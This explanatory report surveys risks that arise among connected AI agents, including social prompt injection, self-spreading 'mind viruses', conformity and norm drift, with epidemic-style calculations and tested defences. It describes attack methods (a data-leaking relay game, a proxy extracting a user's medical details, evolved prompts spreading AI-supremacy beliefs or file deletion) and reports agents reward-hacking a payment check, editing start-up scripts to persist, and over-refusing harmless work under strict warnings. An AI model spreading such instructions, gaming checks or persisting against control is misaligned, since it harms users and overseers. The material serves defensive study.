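# Ecosystem risk among AI agents: prompt injection, echo chambers and norm drift that arise from interaction

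## From single models to connected populations of agents

Ecosystem risk is the risk of harm that depends on how AI agents connect to and influence one another. It can exist even when each agent passes its own tests. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, instructions and usually stored memory, so it can act over many steps instead of answering a single question. Companies and private users now run many agents that read one another's messages, vote on one another's work, edit the same code and consult the same files.

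Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, give the example of a customer who contacts several service agents at one company. Each agent grants a credit within its own approval limit, but together the credits exceed the company's cap for any one customer. Model-level assessment, in which a tester examines one model or agent in isolation, could easily miss the problem because each agent kept to its own limit.

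### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It retains nothing from one call to the next, so anything it should take into account must be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. A program around the model assembles this context and calls the model. If the reply requests a tool, such as a web browser or a file editor, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

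Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group at Northeastern University, describes one widely accessible design. OpenClaw is an open-source program for running personal agents that exchange messages with their owners through apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. A timer wakes the agent about every 30 minutes, so it can check email or do maintenance even when nobody has written to it. Plain text files shape most of an agent's behaviour. One holds its operating instructions, including safety rules and guidance on when to speak in a group chat, and another describes its personality and values. The agent also keeps daily logs and occasionally copies important information from them into a memory file, which it rereads in later sessions after the program has cleared its working context. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions, so its behaviour depends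 partly on what it wrote in earlier sessions.

According to its documentation, OpenClaw starts a session by inserting the configuration files into the system prompt, the opening block of text that carries standing instructions. In one mode, a message that arrives while the agent is working enters the current run before the next call to the model. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, notes that tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning all accumulate in the context, and that models recall information less accurately as the context grows. Both problems give developers a reason to move information out of the context and into files. Anthropic's memory tool lets its Claude models create, read, update and delete files outside the context window.

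A working agent's context may contain its owner's instructions, an old note from its memory file, the text of a web page and a message from another agent. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text. Labels can mark who wrote what, and training can teach a model to give more weight to the owner's words, but neither guarantees that it will. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". SQL injection is an old attack on databases in which someone types a command into a form field that should hold a name. Programmers can stop it by sending their own command to the database separately from the user's data, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

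Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. When the text arrives through other agents' messages, posts or shared files, it is called social prompt injection. Agents that work together can rarely ignore each other, because they often have good reason to act on what their partners send.

### The interaction graph

An interaction graph maps which agents can read or message which others, with agents as nodes and the channels between them as links. A link can be one-way. For example, an agent that writes reports may be able to read the accounts agent's log but not write to it. Agents can also be linked without messaging each other. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, counts agents as interacting when they modify a shared environment. A shared folder, for instance, connects the agents that write to it with the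 agents that read it. Moltbook, a social network where agents post, comment and vote while people watch, connects its agents in the same way.

A hop is the passage of a message or idea from one agent to another. Three small graphs show how much the pattern of links matters.

In a chain of four agents, A passes its work to B, B to C, and C to D. D receives only what C passes on. B or C can stop an error, but either can also introduce one that no later agent can detect.

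In a fully connected group of four, each agent reads the other three, which makes six pairs. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A claim reaches everyone in one hop, and each agent may then read it again when the others repeat it.

A network with a few hubs can connect every agent with far fewer links. Suppose that ten agents include two hubs, and that each hub exchanges messages with the other hub and with four ordinary agents of its own. Nine links connect everyone, compared with 45 in a fully connected group of ten, and no message needs more than three hops. How far an error spreads depends mostly on the hubs. An error that starts at an ordinary agent stops at its hub unless the hub repeats it, while an error at a hub reaches five agents in one step.

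The map leaves out timing, so Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the broader concept of interaction topology, which also includes the order in which agents speak and the rule that combines their outputs.

### A test for ecosystem risk

An experimenter can test whether a harm is an ecosystem risk by keeping the models, their instructions and their tasks fixed, changing only the links between agents, the votes or the shared memory, and measuring how often the harm occurs. If the rate changes, at least part of the harm depends on the connections. Otherwise, the cause probably lies within individual agents, where model-level assessment has a fair chance of finding it.

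Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, ran a well-controlled version of this test. Two specialist agents and a coordinator prepared a recommendation, and a fourth agent, the executor, then chose one action. Zhu generated the recommendation once and kept it fixed, then gave the executor that recommendation, a neutral placebo in the same format, or no message. The executor's model, tools and permissions stayed the same. In the risky version of each task, a required condition, such as an approval, had not been met. The executor violated policy in 21.4% of these cases with the recommendation, 5.0% with the placebo and 1.0% with no message. The small difference between the placebo and no message suggests that most of the effect came from the recommendation's content. Zhu's follow-up analysis supports this, finding that violations depended heavily on whether the recommendation was to check the condition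 first or to act at once.

Messages also prevented harm. In a further set of tasks, the executor could not look up the condition unless another agent supplied the route. Delivering the real message raised safe completion by 74.2 percentage points over no message and cut violations by 10.0 points, so removing links between agents is not a general solution. Zhu designed the tasks to have these opposite information needs, so the figures measure the effect of a message under known conditions, not how often deployed teams fail.

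The order in which agents act can also change the outcome. Bajaj and colleagues had four agents with fixed roles, including a regulator and a risk manager, judge synthetic credit applications one after another, in all 24 possible orders. With a small model, the approval rate ranged from 67% to above 95% depending on the order. Larger models still showed a spread, given as 14 points in one passage of the paper and above 21 in another. The effect of order disappeared when the agents voted independently and a judge model combined their votes. However, when the small model was the judge, it approved about 98% of applicants, good and bad risks alike.

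Such results suggest that topology matters, but Bajaj and colleagues go too far in concluding from them that it determines safety and the model's weights do not. Their models date from 2024, and *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed picture when it varied roles, links and shared memory in turn. The rate at which agents carried out harmful requests often changed considerably, and no design was safest in every setting. For models with strong safety training, however, the rate barely changed in most settings, so a better model can evidently offset some of the risk from a poor arrangement.

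Some failures are easier to absorb than others. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, switching to a different model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while arranging the agents in a flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. These runs failed at their tasks, so the finding concerns reliability more than harm.

Comparing rates over many runs does not explain what went wrong in any one of them. To address this, Ma and colleagues use a stricter test. They count a broken rule as an interaction failure only if the record shows where the agents' work intersected, how that interaction contributed to the breach, and which steps link the two.

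### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists studied systems of many agents long before language models. The broadest early account of the risks from populations of advanced AI agents was *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system, a criterion similar to the test above. It sorts the remaining risks into three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, agents with different goals come into conflict, and agents cooperate where they should compete.

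They also named seven risk factors that can cause these failures. Four relate directly to ecosystem risk. Network effects are large changes in a group's behaviour caused by small changes in its members or links. Selection pressures favour some behaviours, including undesirable ones, over others. Destabilising dynamics arise when systems adapt to one another and produce runaway loops. Multi-agent security covers the new openings for attack. The other three factors are information asymmetries, difficulties of commitment and trust, and emergent agency, meaning goals or capabilities that appear only at the level of the group.

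Much of this was a forecast. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in its February 2025 announcement, *New Report*, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. The controlled experiments by Zhu and by Hagag and colleagues came more than a year later.

### The feedback loop

In a feedback loop, part of a system's output returns as its input, which can amplify or damp a disturbance. Hammond and colleagues illustrate runaway loops with the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that automated trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

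Among language-model agents, the loop runs through text. An agent reads something, acts on it and leaves a trace, such as a message, a piece of code or a log entry. Votes or software may then rank the trace, which affects how many agents see it, or a file may store it, which affects how long it lasts. Other agents read the trace into their context and act in turn. The loop is not harmful in itself, because it can spread corrections as well as errors.

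An invented office with four agents, all running on the same model, shows where things can go wrong. The mail agent sorts incoming email, the purchasing agent compares suppliers, the accounts agent prepares payments, and the reporting agent writes a summary for the manager. All four read a log of finished tasks and a shared channel that ranks posts by votes. Each agent has passed its own tests.

For example, a supplier's email contains an instruction for every agent handling the order to copy a payment note into its records. The mail agent includes the instruction in its summary. The purchasing agent copies it and passes it to the accounts agent, which normally acts on the purchasing agent's messages. The instruction has now spread by social prompt injection to an agent two hops from the one that first read it.

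On Tuesday the purchasing agent asks which of two suppliers is cheaper. The mail agent names one without opening the price lists, and the other two agree with the first reply. This tendency to adopt a view because others in the group hold it is called conformity. The reporting agent then writes that three agents have confirmed the price. The summary has no provenance (a record of where a claim came from and who passed it on), so one guess looks like three findings. As the agents reread the summary and cite it to one another, they grow more confident without any new evidence, and the group becomes an echo chamber. The vote makes this worse because a tidy summary with the wrong price can rank above an untidy post with the right one.

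On Wednesday the accounts agent is missing a purchase-order number. The automatic check accepts any payment file with something in that field, so the agent enters zeros. The file passes, and the log lists it as accepted. Entering zeros here is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. By Thursday the purchasing agent is entering zeros as well. Nobody decided to drop the rule about order numbers, but the group has undergone norm drift, a change in what it treats as acceptable.

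On Friday the accounts agent writes in its memory file that zeros are fine when a number is missing. Over the weekend the program clears the agent's working context. On Monday the agent reads the note and keeps entering zeros, with no record of how the practice began.

The test applies to each step. Without the shared log, for example, the purchasing agent would not have seen the zeros pass. But the accounts agent would have taken its shortcut anyway, and a good evaluation of that agent alone might have caught it.

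### Attacks and accidents

Only the supplier's email involves anyone who wanted to cause harm. Hammond and colleagues likewise separate errors that spread by accident from errors that a malicious party introduces. In a small experiment on accidental errors, they had one model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they checked whether the model could still answer ten factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

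Schroeder de Witt traces the field of multi-agent security to a 2023 workshop. Its main concerns include secret collusion between agents and coordinated attacks by many of them. A defender can look for the source of an attack, block it and filter out text that resembles the attack. The same defences do little against accidental harm, because the messages that carry it may be sincere attempts to help. In Zhu's experiment, the recommendations came from the team's own agents as they did the task normally, and violations still rose.

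The two can also combine. Once the accounts agent in the invented office accepts zeros in place of an order number, a fraudster no longer needs prompt injection to get paid for goods that nobody ordered.

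## How instructions and goals spread from agent to agent

In the invented office, the supplier's instruction reached the accounts agent through social prompt injection. Such an instruction spreads in four steps and stops if any step fails.

An instruction enters an agent's context when the agent reads text that someone planted in an email, web page or shared document, or that another agent passed on. The agent adopts the instruction if it treats the text as something to act on. It may then store the instruction in a file, which it must do for the instruction to outlast its current context. Finally, the agent retransmits the instruction by putting it into a message, post or file that another agent reads.

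Suppose an agent adopts a planted instruction 80% of the time, stores it in 80% of those cases, and passes it on in 80% of the cases where it is stored. Because these chances multiply, the instruction gets through all three steps only about 51% of the time. To spread an instruction through many agents, an attacker needs text that agents will keep and repeat, which is harder than getting one agent to misbehave once.

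Self-copying prompts date from early 2024. One research group hid them in an image, which simulated agents then passed to one another, and another group put them in emails that AI assistants indexed and later quoted. That October, *Prompt Infection* (2024) showed that text could copy itself directly between cooperating agents and lead them to leak data.

The form of an instruction affects how far it travels. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested chains of up to five hops among OpenClaw agents. In two of its three attacks, agents passed on, unchanged, a web link or a skill file (a package of instructions that agents can install), and the chains averaged more than four hops. In the third, each agent wrote its own message to the next. Along the way, a coordinator's order became a peer's suggestion and its directions grew vaguer. Each hop succeeded 74% of the time, and chains averaged three hops.

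In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), an attack exploited agents' trust in their partners' messages to pass a request from an agent with few permissions to one with more, so the attacker never had to reach the more powerful agent directly. How fast the instruction spread depended mainly on how often a timer woke the agents. When the interval was short, every agent within reach could pick up the instruction within minutes.

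Agents may be more likely to take a prohibited action when it continues work already under way than when someone requests it directly. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 20 scenarios in which an agent could either take a prohibited action or resolve the problem safely. Given a legitimate task, agents took the prohibited action in 0% to 5% of runs, depending on the model. When told to continue from a history in which the work had already reached the point of the prohibited action, they took it in 40% to 95% of runs. Those rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the same harmful request was made directly. The history appeared as the agent's own earlier work, so an ordinary message from someone else would probably have less effect. Each scenario ran only once per condition.

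### Tests on a live platform

Most of these attacks took place in purpose-built simulations, but Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform. More than 100 agents there posted on a forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings and traded goods on behalf of human owners. They ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to variants of GPT-5, and a timer activated each agent every few minutes. They had accumulated weeks of conversation before the tests. The platform already had some safeguards. Agents had to wait 30 minutes between posts, faced limits on how often they could use tools, and lost access to some tools if their reputation scores fell too low.

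In the relay test, the attacker sent one message to one agent and did nothing more. The message described a game in which each player looks up its owner's private wallet data, sends it back, picks another agent from the directory and forwards the rules. All six agents in the test group complied. After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls at the owners' expense. A message that leaks data can also exhaust the budget for an agent's real work.

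The test shows that such a chain can run to completion among working agents. It is unclear how often this would happen, because Microsoft Research describes only one chain and gives no breakdown by model.

An attacker's goal can spread between agents without self-copying text. In one test, the attacker wanted personal information about the owner of one agent, the target, but never contacted that agent. The attacker asked another agent, the proxy, to act as the target's "onboarding buddy", find out about its setup and report back. Rather than forward this request, the proxy wrote its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the target disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the proxy passed all of this to the attacker.

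After the first hop, the messages contained no trace of the attacker. The target saw only a colleague offering help, and a filter searching for copies of the attacker's text would have found none. Someone who could read the whole message log could have followed the request back to its source, but neither agent could see the whole log. Microsoft Research also got agents to accept false claims by making several accounts appear to confirm them.

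Resistance to attacks spread through the same channels. One agent, whose instructions contained only a general line about protecting its owner's data, began to post warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had previously worked, and some newcomers picked up the norm before they encountered any attack. Microsoft Research calls these early signs, and only a few agents started the change. There was no comparison group without the manifesto, so it is uncertain how much the manifesto contributed.

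### Mind viruses in a coding team

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, examined whether agents could persuade one another to adopt new goals. The paper defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes agents pass it on once they adopt it. In some earlier attacks, software copied the planted text automatically, but in this study an agent had to persuade another agent through ordinary messages.

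Their first setting was a team of six coding agents. The agents drew tasks from a shared queue, worked on the same files, sent one another private messages and kept memory files. One agent was a plant with the mind virus in its system prompt, and it could only send messages. Each agent had 30 turns.

The researchers tested four kinds of belief. Concern for the welfare of AI systems and love of whales were mostly benign. The other two were the supremacy of one country (China, America or Germany) and the supremacy of AI over people. To find wording that would spread, the researchers used a simple form of artificial evolution. In each round, a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote a pool of candidate prompts, and the researchers scored each version by how well it spread and kept the best for the next round. They usually ran nine rounds. They chose Kimi because Claude models refused to write mind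 viruses.

Judging infection is difficult because an agent may discuss an idea without adopting it. At the end of each run, the agents received a warning that their context was about to be erased and had one last turn to write down what mattered to them. A judge model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. For the whale virus, an agent that only repeated a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to adopt the cause as its own, for instance by building a tool or proposing specific action. This strict threshold probably misses some weaker influence, but it makes the positive results more convincing.

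Whether a virus spread depended heavily on the model and on how harmful the belief was. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Concern for AI welfare spread in every model tested except DeepSeek V3.2, which never wrote to its memory file, apparently because it lacked the skill. A team of agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped its coding tasks to write software for interpreting whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, although it had no email.

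The harmful viruses changed what agents did as well as what they wrote. Gemini agents with the AI-supremacy virus put manifestos into shared files and edited start-up scripts so the message would persist. Some discussed "purging" colleagues that had not joined. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to change settings on the cloud service it was running on. Truly harmful actions were rare, according to the paper.

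Adoption also depended on which agents could message each other. In the fully connected team, the planted agent could message everyone. Adoption was much lower when it could reach only one colleague, which in turn could reach the rest, so that the virus needed two hops. However, the researchers had evolved the prompts in the fully connected team, and prompts selected for two hops might have done better.

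### Mind viruses across cleared contexts

In the coding team, the planted agent could keep sending messages to reinforce the idea. The second setting removed that advantage by limiting each pair of agents to one session of ten turns each, after which the program cleared their contexts and left only their files. Each infected agent then met a new partner. At each hop, the researchers ran several of these meetings in parallel and recorded the share of new partners that became infected. An agent counted as infected only if its files contained the virus and enough direction to make the agent spread it after restarting with no memory of the conversation.

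As in OpenClaw, each agent had a memory file and a "soul" file. The soul file was an editable description of the agent's character and goals, which the program inserted into the system prompt.

Three of the beliefs evolved in the coding team survived ten hops in this chain, but their content faded. One cause was that the new beliefs blended with the default soul file, which already instructed agents to be helpful and direct. The other was that each agent put the idea in its own words and tended to make it more acceptable. The same happened to some viruses evolved for the chain itself. A message about American dominance became one about the importance of the computer systems that the agents ran on. A message about the rights of AI systems was reduced to the custom of treating the next agent as a real mind. The infection rate did not fall as the content faded, so agents kept passing messages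 on even after the original belief was lost.

Evolving the prompts produced some that told each agent to copy the text word for word. These could keep a belief mostly intact over many hops, although many that did well in short tests still faded in longer chains.

The researchers also evolved viruses that carried one of four actions: writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, silently tampering with a program that records changes to code, deleting a user's files, or running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread among both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, even though Haiku had resisted every openly harmful ideology. The prompts presented each action as useful, for example by describing the file deletion as tidying up a shared computer. An attempt to make Haiku agents leak secrets failed.

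The virus spread more often when agents stored it in their soul files, which return automatically in the system prompt, than when they stored it in another file they had to find. Agents that used their soul files infected their next partner 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that used another file. When agents in the second group failed, it was usually because they missed or ignored the instruction after waking up and never raised the subject.

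Resistance also depended on the virus's content. GPT-5.4, which had been immune to AI supremacy in the coding team, was roughly as susceptible to the action viruses as Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 was immune even when the virus was in its own soul file, deleting the text and warning its partner. Because the researchers had tuned their prompts mainly for Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, a low rate in another model might only mean that the wording did not suit it. They could largely rule this out for Sonnet because viruses evolved directly against it also failed.

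An agent's situation mattered as much as its model. Agents with an empty soul file and nothing to do were easier to infect. Agents with tasks spread the virus less, mainly because the work distracted them. A vivid personality gave no protection. For example, an agent playing a pirate accepted an installation script while staying in character.

Agents did not always copy the messages word for word, so natural selection could act on the variations. In chains of 20 hops, some altered versions of the cryptocurrency and installation viruses were more infectious than the originals. Successful changes included softer language and a growing list of the agents that had carried the message.

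Many of the evolved prompts also shared an odd vocabulary of resonance, persistence, consciousness and science-fiction "nodes". This vocabulary came largely from the model that wrote the prompts, since prompts generated without selection used it about as often. Removing it tended to weaken the harmful ideologies, but the prompts could spread without it.

### A short warning and a limited risk

The strongest evidence against the danger of mind viruses is that a short warning was enough to stop them. The researchers added a paragraph to the default soul file telling agents that some ideas try to spread themselves, and that they should refuse any request that asks them both to do something and to pass the request on to the next agent. None of the action viruses spread among agents that had this warning. Some of these agents persuaded their infected partners to clean up their own files.

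Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to evolve viruses that could get past the warning. They tested more than 150 prompts over 15 generations, and gave the model that rewrote them full transcripts of each failure. No virus got further than one hop, and the best, which used much subtler wording about spreading, got that far about 5% of the time. A plausible reason is that a virus needs a clear instruction to pass it on, which is exactly what the warning describes. But the test used only Haiku 4.5 and one search method, so it does not rule out a more sophisticated attack that first persuades the model to ignore its system prompt.

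Spread was also difficult on a simulated social network, where infected agents could communicate only through posts. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, other posts competed for their attention, and their own reposts diluted the instruction. No virus that relied on persuasion spread to a second agent. The researchers had some success only when they let an installation script overwrite the soul file, a method closer to an ordinary computer virus.

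The paper concludes that mind viruses pose "a real but currently limited risk". Building one is laborious, and it may fail on another model. Efforts to stop people from talking models into harmful behaviour also protect against harmful viruses. Attackers often have easier options, too. In many agent teams, control of one agent already gives access to the shared computer, and on an open forum it is simpler to flood the site with posts. The paper predicts that viruses will become more useful to attackers if companies use more specialised agents, because a chain of messages may then be the only way to reach an agent with valuable permissions. An established virus would also be hard to remove, since any infected agent left running could reinfect the others.

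### Spread through ordinary files

A later study gives reason to doubt how long the risk will stay limited. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied assistants that could not message each other. Each belonged to a different person in a simulated workplace or household and had a private memory. The people asked their assistants to read, write and edit documents, then shared those documents with one another. The researchers planted an instruction in one document and tracked whether it spread into an assistant's memory and from there into other documents.

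Their method avoided the problem of retelling. The planted text told each assistant to remember a goal and to send every new document through a server the attacker controlled. The assistant wrote the goal and the instruction into its draft, and the server replaced them with a clean copy. The researchers set this template for each model before the final tests, then used it with goals and documents that had not been used to develop it. In *Mind Viruses*, by contrast, each belief or action needed its own evolved prompt.

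Across 36 simulated settings, the goal reached 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% on Kimi-K2.6, 85% on GPT-OSS-120B and 98% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Stronger models were more expensive to attack. Finding a working template for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development runs, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the expense. They argue that the search on Grok 4.6 might have succeeded with a larger budget, since results on GPT-5.6 Luna were similarly poor at a comparable stage.

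The attack depends on assistants being able to send documents to an unknown server, which operators can block. When assistants had to reproduce the instructions from memory alone, the instructions degraded each time they passed to another assistant. A ready-made classifier screened new memories for instructions from anyone other than the user. It caught every infected memory and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Defence therefore takes little effort in this case too, but OpenClaw, which ran the assistants in the study, applies neither safeguard by default. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also cites a September 2026 report in which OpenAI describes self-copying injections that emerged while it trained its models against attacks. These spread through emails, files and Slack messages, though OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

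### When an outbreak grows

Whether an instruction dies out or spreads widely depends on how many new infections each infected agent causes. If an infected agent makes *k* new contacts and infects each with probability *p*, it causes *pk* new infections on average. The number of new infections tends to grow with each generation if *pk* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

Suppose that *p* is 0.16 and *k* is 10. Then *pk* is 1.6, so 10 infected agents would infect about 16 more, and those 16 would infect about 26. Chance still matters in the first few steps, and if each contact is independent, about 31% of outbreaks that start from a single agent die out.

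Immune agents waste some of the virus's opportunities. If a share *s* of agents is immune, the average falls to *pk*(1 − *s*). Setting this equal to 1 gives a threshold of

*s* = 1 − 1/(*pk*) = 1 − 1/1.6 = 37.5%.

Once more than 37.5% of agents are immune, the outbreak shrinks. The warning in the soul file could therefore protect a whole population even if many owners never installed it. But a more infectious virus raises the threshold. At the 55% rate that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured for agents with infected soul files, the outbreak grows if each infected agent contacts two new agents. If each contacts ten, about 82% of agents would have to be immune to stop the growth. The 55% rate comes from pairs of agents that a program put in direct conversation, so it is probably too high for looser networks.

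These calculations assume that every agent has the same number of contacts, and hubs change the result considerably. In a randomly wired network where 90 agents have 4 links each and 10 have 40, the average is 7.6 links. If every agent had 7.6 links, an infected agent could pass the virus on through 6.6 of them, since it caught the virus through the other one. With *p* = 0.1, it would cause 0.66 new infections, and the outbreak would fade after reaching about three agents.

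With hubs, the average is misleading, because a virus that follows links is more likely to arrive at an agent that has many of them. The 10 hubs own 400 of the 760 link ends, so a link chosen at random leads to a hub 53% of the time. A hub has 39 other links to pass the virus along, and an ordinary agent has 3. The general formula for new infections per infected agent is

*p* × (mean of *k*² − mean of *k*) / (mean of *k*),

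where *k* now counts all of an agent's links. The mean of *k*² is 174.4, so the result is 0.1 × (174.4 − 7.6)/7.6, or about 2.2. The same number of links, arranged differently, turns a fading outbreak into a growing one.

Hubs are also the best place to stop the virus. If immunity is assigned at random, about 54% of the agents in this network must be immune to stop the spread. Making only the 10 hubs immune cuts the average number of new infections per infected agent to 0.14, because most links from ordinary agents lead to hubs, which can no longer be infected.

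The formula describes the early stage of an outbreak in a large network, so the 90 and 10 are best read as percentages. It assumes that links form at random, that each link offers one independent chance of infection, and that *p* is the same for every agent and every hop. Real groups break all of these assumptions. A group of a hundred agents soon runs out of uninfected members, and in tight clusters many contacts reach agents that are already infected. Instructions can weaken as agents reword them. Agents that share a model may also fail together, and an average *p* then hides whether a particular population nearly always resists or nearly always gives in. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists similar problems and warns against treating such a calculation as a forecast.

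In measured outbreaks, a minority of infected agents causes most of the transmissions, as expected. *Share-Borne AI Virus* ran 12 larger simulations with 30 agents each, in which agents infected early passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. More than half of the infected agents infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders had the most readers in its simulation.

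The number of contacts is also easy to underestimate. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate software environments with the default settings of a public evaluation tool, and found that one could read data from the other over a shared network. On a forum where every agent reads every post, each agent has all the others as contacts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that a tenfold fall in *p* makes no difference if the number of contacts grows tenfold. It calculates that on such a forum even the most resistant model it considered would pass the threshold once there were more than ten agents. This probably overstates the danger, because the calculation uses the rate at which injected instructions succeed once, and an agent that obeys an instruction may not repeat it. On the simulated social network in *Mind Viruses*, the spread failed at the retransmission step.

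### Hop limits, rate limits and quarantine

Microsoft Research recommends hop limits, rate limits, quarantine for suspected outbreaks, and logs of which agent told what to whom. It does not report how well these measures work, but the spread condition gives some idea.

A hop limit makes the platform discard a message after a set number of hops. If each infected agent infects 1.6 others, a limit of two hops holds an outbreak to about five agents on average, including the first, and a limit of three hops to about nine. The limit also blocks useful messages. In the ten-agent network with two hubs described earlier, a two-hop limit would stop each ordinary agent from reaching the four ordinary agents on the other side. A hop counter also fails if an agent puts the instruction in a new message, as the proxy did in Microsoft's test, or stores it in a file for later. To count those hops, the platform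 would have to track where an instruction came from even after agents rewrite it.

Rate limits reduce the number of contacts an agent makes per hour. Wu and colleagues calculate the average number of new infections per infected agent as the contact rate, times the average time an agent stays infected, times the probability of adoption. An agent that makes two contacts an hour and stays infected for five hours makes ten contacts. Halving its contact rate lowers the average in the earlier example from 1.6 new infections to 0.8, which is enough to end the outbreak. But if the virus is in a file that nobody cleans, the agent stays infected indefinitely, and a rate limit only delays the spread, though the delay gives people time to notice. In Microsoft's relay test, the limits on actions stopped the message only after it had reached all six agents. Tighter limits would also have delayed urgent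 and legitimate messages.

Quarantine shortens the time an infected agent can infect others. It works best on hubs, which are also the agents a team most needs. As Zhu's experiment showed, cutting off a message can keep an agent from finishing its task safely. Isolating agents may not be enough, because documents can spread the infection too. In one of the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document went on infecting readers for 41 time steps and directly infected 14 agents. Cleaning an agent's memory would not have helped for long if the agent then reopened the document.

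The alternative is to leave the channels open and make agents more suspicious. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. The researchers sent one agent an instruction designed to make the team cause an explosion, and the agents passed it along in their own words. Some teams had safety instructions in their system prompts. Others had "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. Each defense had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also works to stop the spread. To measure whether the defenses made agents less cooperative, the researchers recorded in a separate test how often agents complied with odd but harmless requests.

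| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made teams safer, but they also made agents refuse much more harmless work. The effect was greatest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With active instructions, it never caused an explosion, but it accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. Vaccines improved safety by a similar amount with no measurable loss of cooperation, perhaps because agents can see from an example what an attack looks like, while a general warning makes them suspicious of anything unusual.

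Accepting strange requests is only a rough measure of teamwork, and the experiment used older models and 12 fairly simple attacks. Even so, it raises the question of whether agents given the warning in *Mind Viruses* would still pass on a legitimate request, such as a recall notice that every department needs to see. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured how well the warning stopped infection but did not test this.

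## How a population of agents converges on one opinion or convention

A group can adopt a view without any message containing an instruction to pass it on. In the invented office, three agents agreed on the cheaper supplier because one of them answered first and the others went along. An outbreak either grows or dies out, but a conforming group can settle on either of two opinions, and which one may depend on its history.

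### The pull of the majority

Suppose that every agent in a group holds opinion A or opinion B. Let *m* be the share holding A minus the share holding B, so that *m* is 1 when everyone holds A, −1 when everyone holds B and 0 when the group is evenly split. Again and again, a program picks one agent, shows it the others' opinions and asks it to choose. The agent chooses A with probability

*P* = (1 + tanh(*bm* + *h*))/2.

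The function tanh is S-shaped. Near zero it roughly equals its input, and for large inputs it levels off at 1 or −1. The number *b* measures how strongly the majority influences the agent, so an agent with *b* = 0 ignores the group. The number *h* is the agent's own leaning, positive for A and negative for B.

Take *b* = 2 and *h* = −0.2, a fairly strong pull and a slight leaning towards B.

| Share of the group holding A | Chance that the next agent chooses A |
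|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 40.1% |
| 60% | 59.9% |
| 75% | 83.2% |
| 90% | 94.3% |
| 100% | 97.3% |

A's share grows wherever the chance in the second column is higher than the share in the first, and shrinks wherever it is lower. A group that starts above about 60% A settles at 96.5% A, where the two columns are equal, while a group that starts below that ends up almost 99% B.

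Only 40% of these agents would choose A if they saw an even split. Yet a population that starts at A stays there, because each agent sees a large majority for A on its turn. A group can therefore hold a view that most of its members would reject if they saw no majority.

This requires a pull above 1 and a leaning that is not too strong. With *b* = 2, the A state disappears once fewer than about 26% of agents would choose A at an even split. In a finite group, chance can also carry opinion back across the dividing line, but the expected time until this happens grows exponentially with group size.

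### Fifty agents and a hundred questions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that this curve closely fits the behaviour of real language models. They write the input to tanh as β(*m* + *h*), so the worked example has β = 2 and *h* = −0.1 in their notation. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours.

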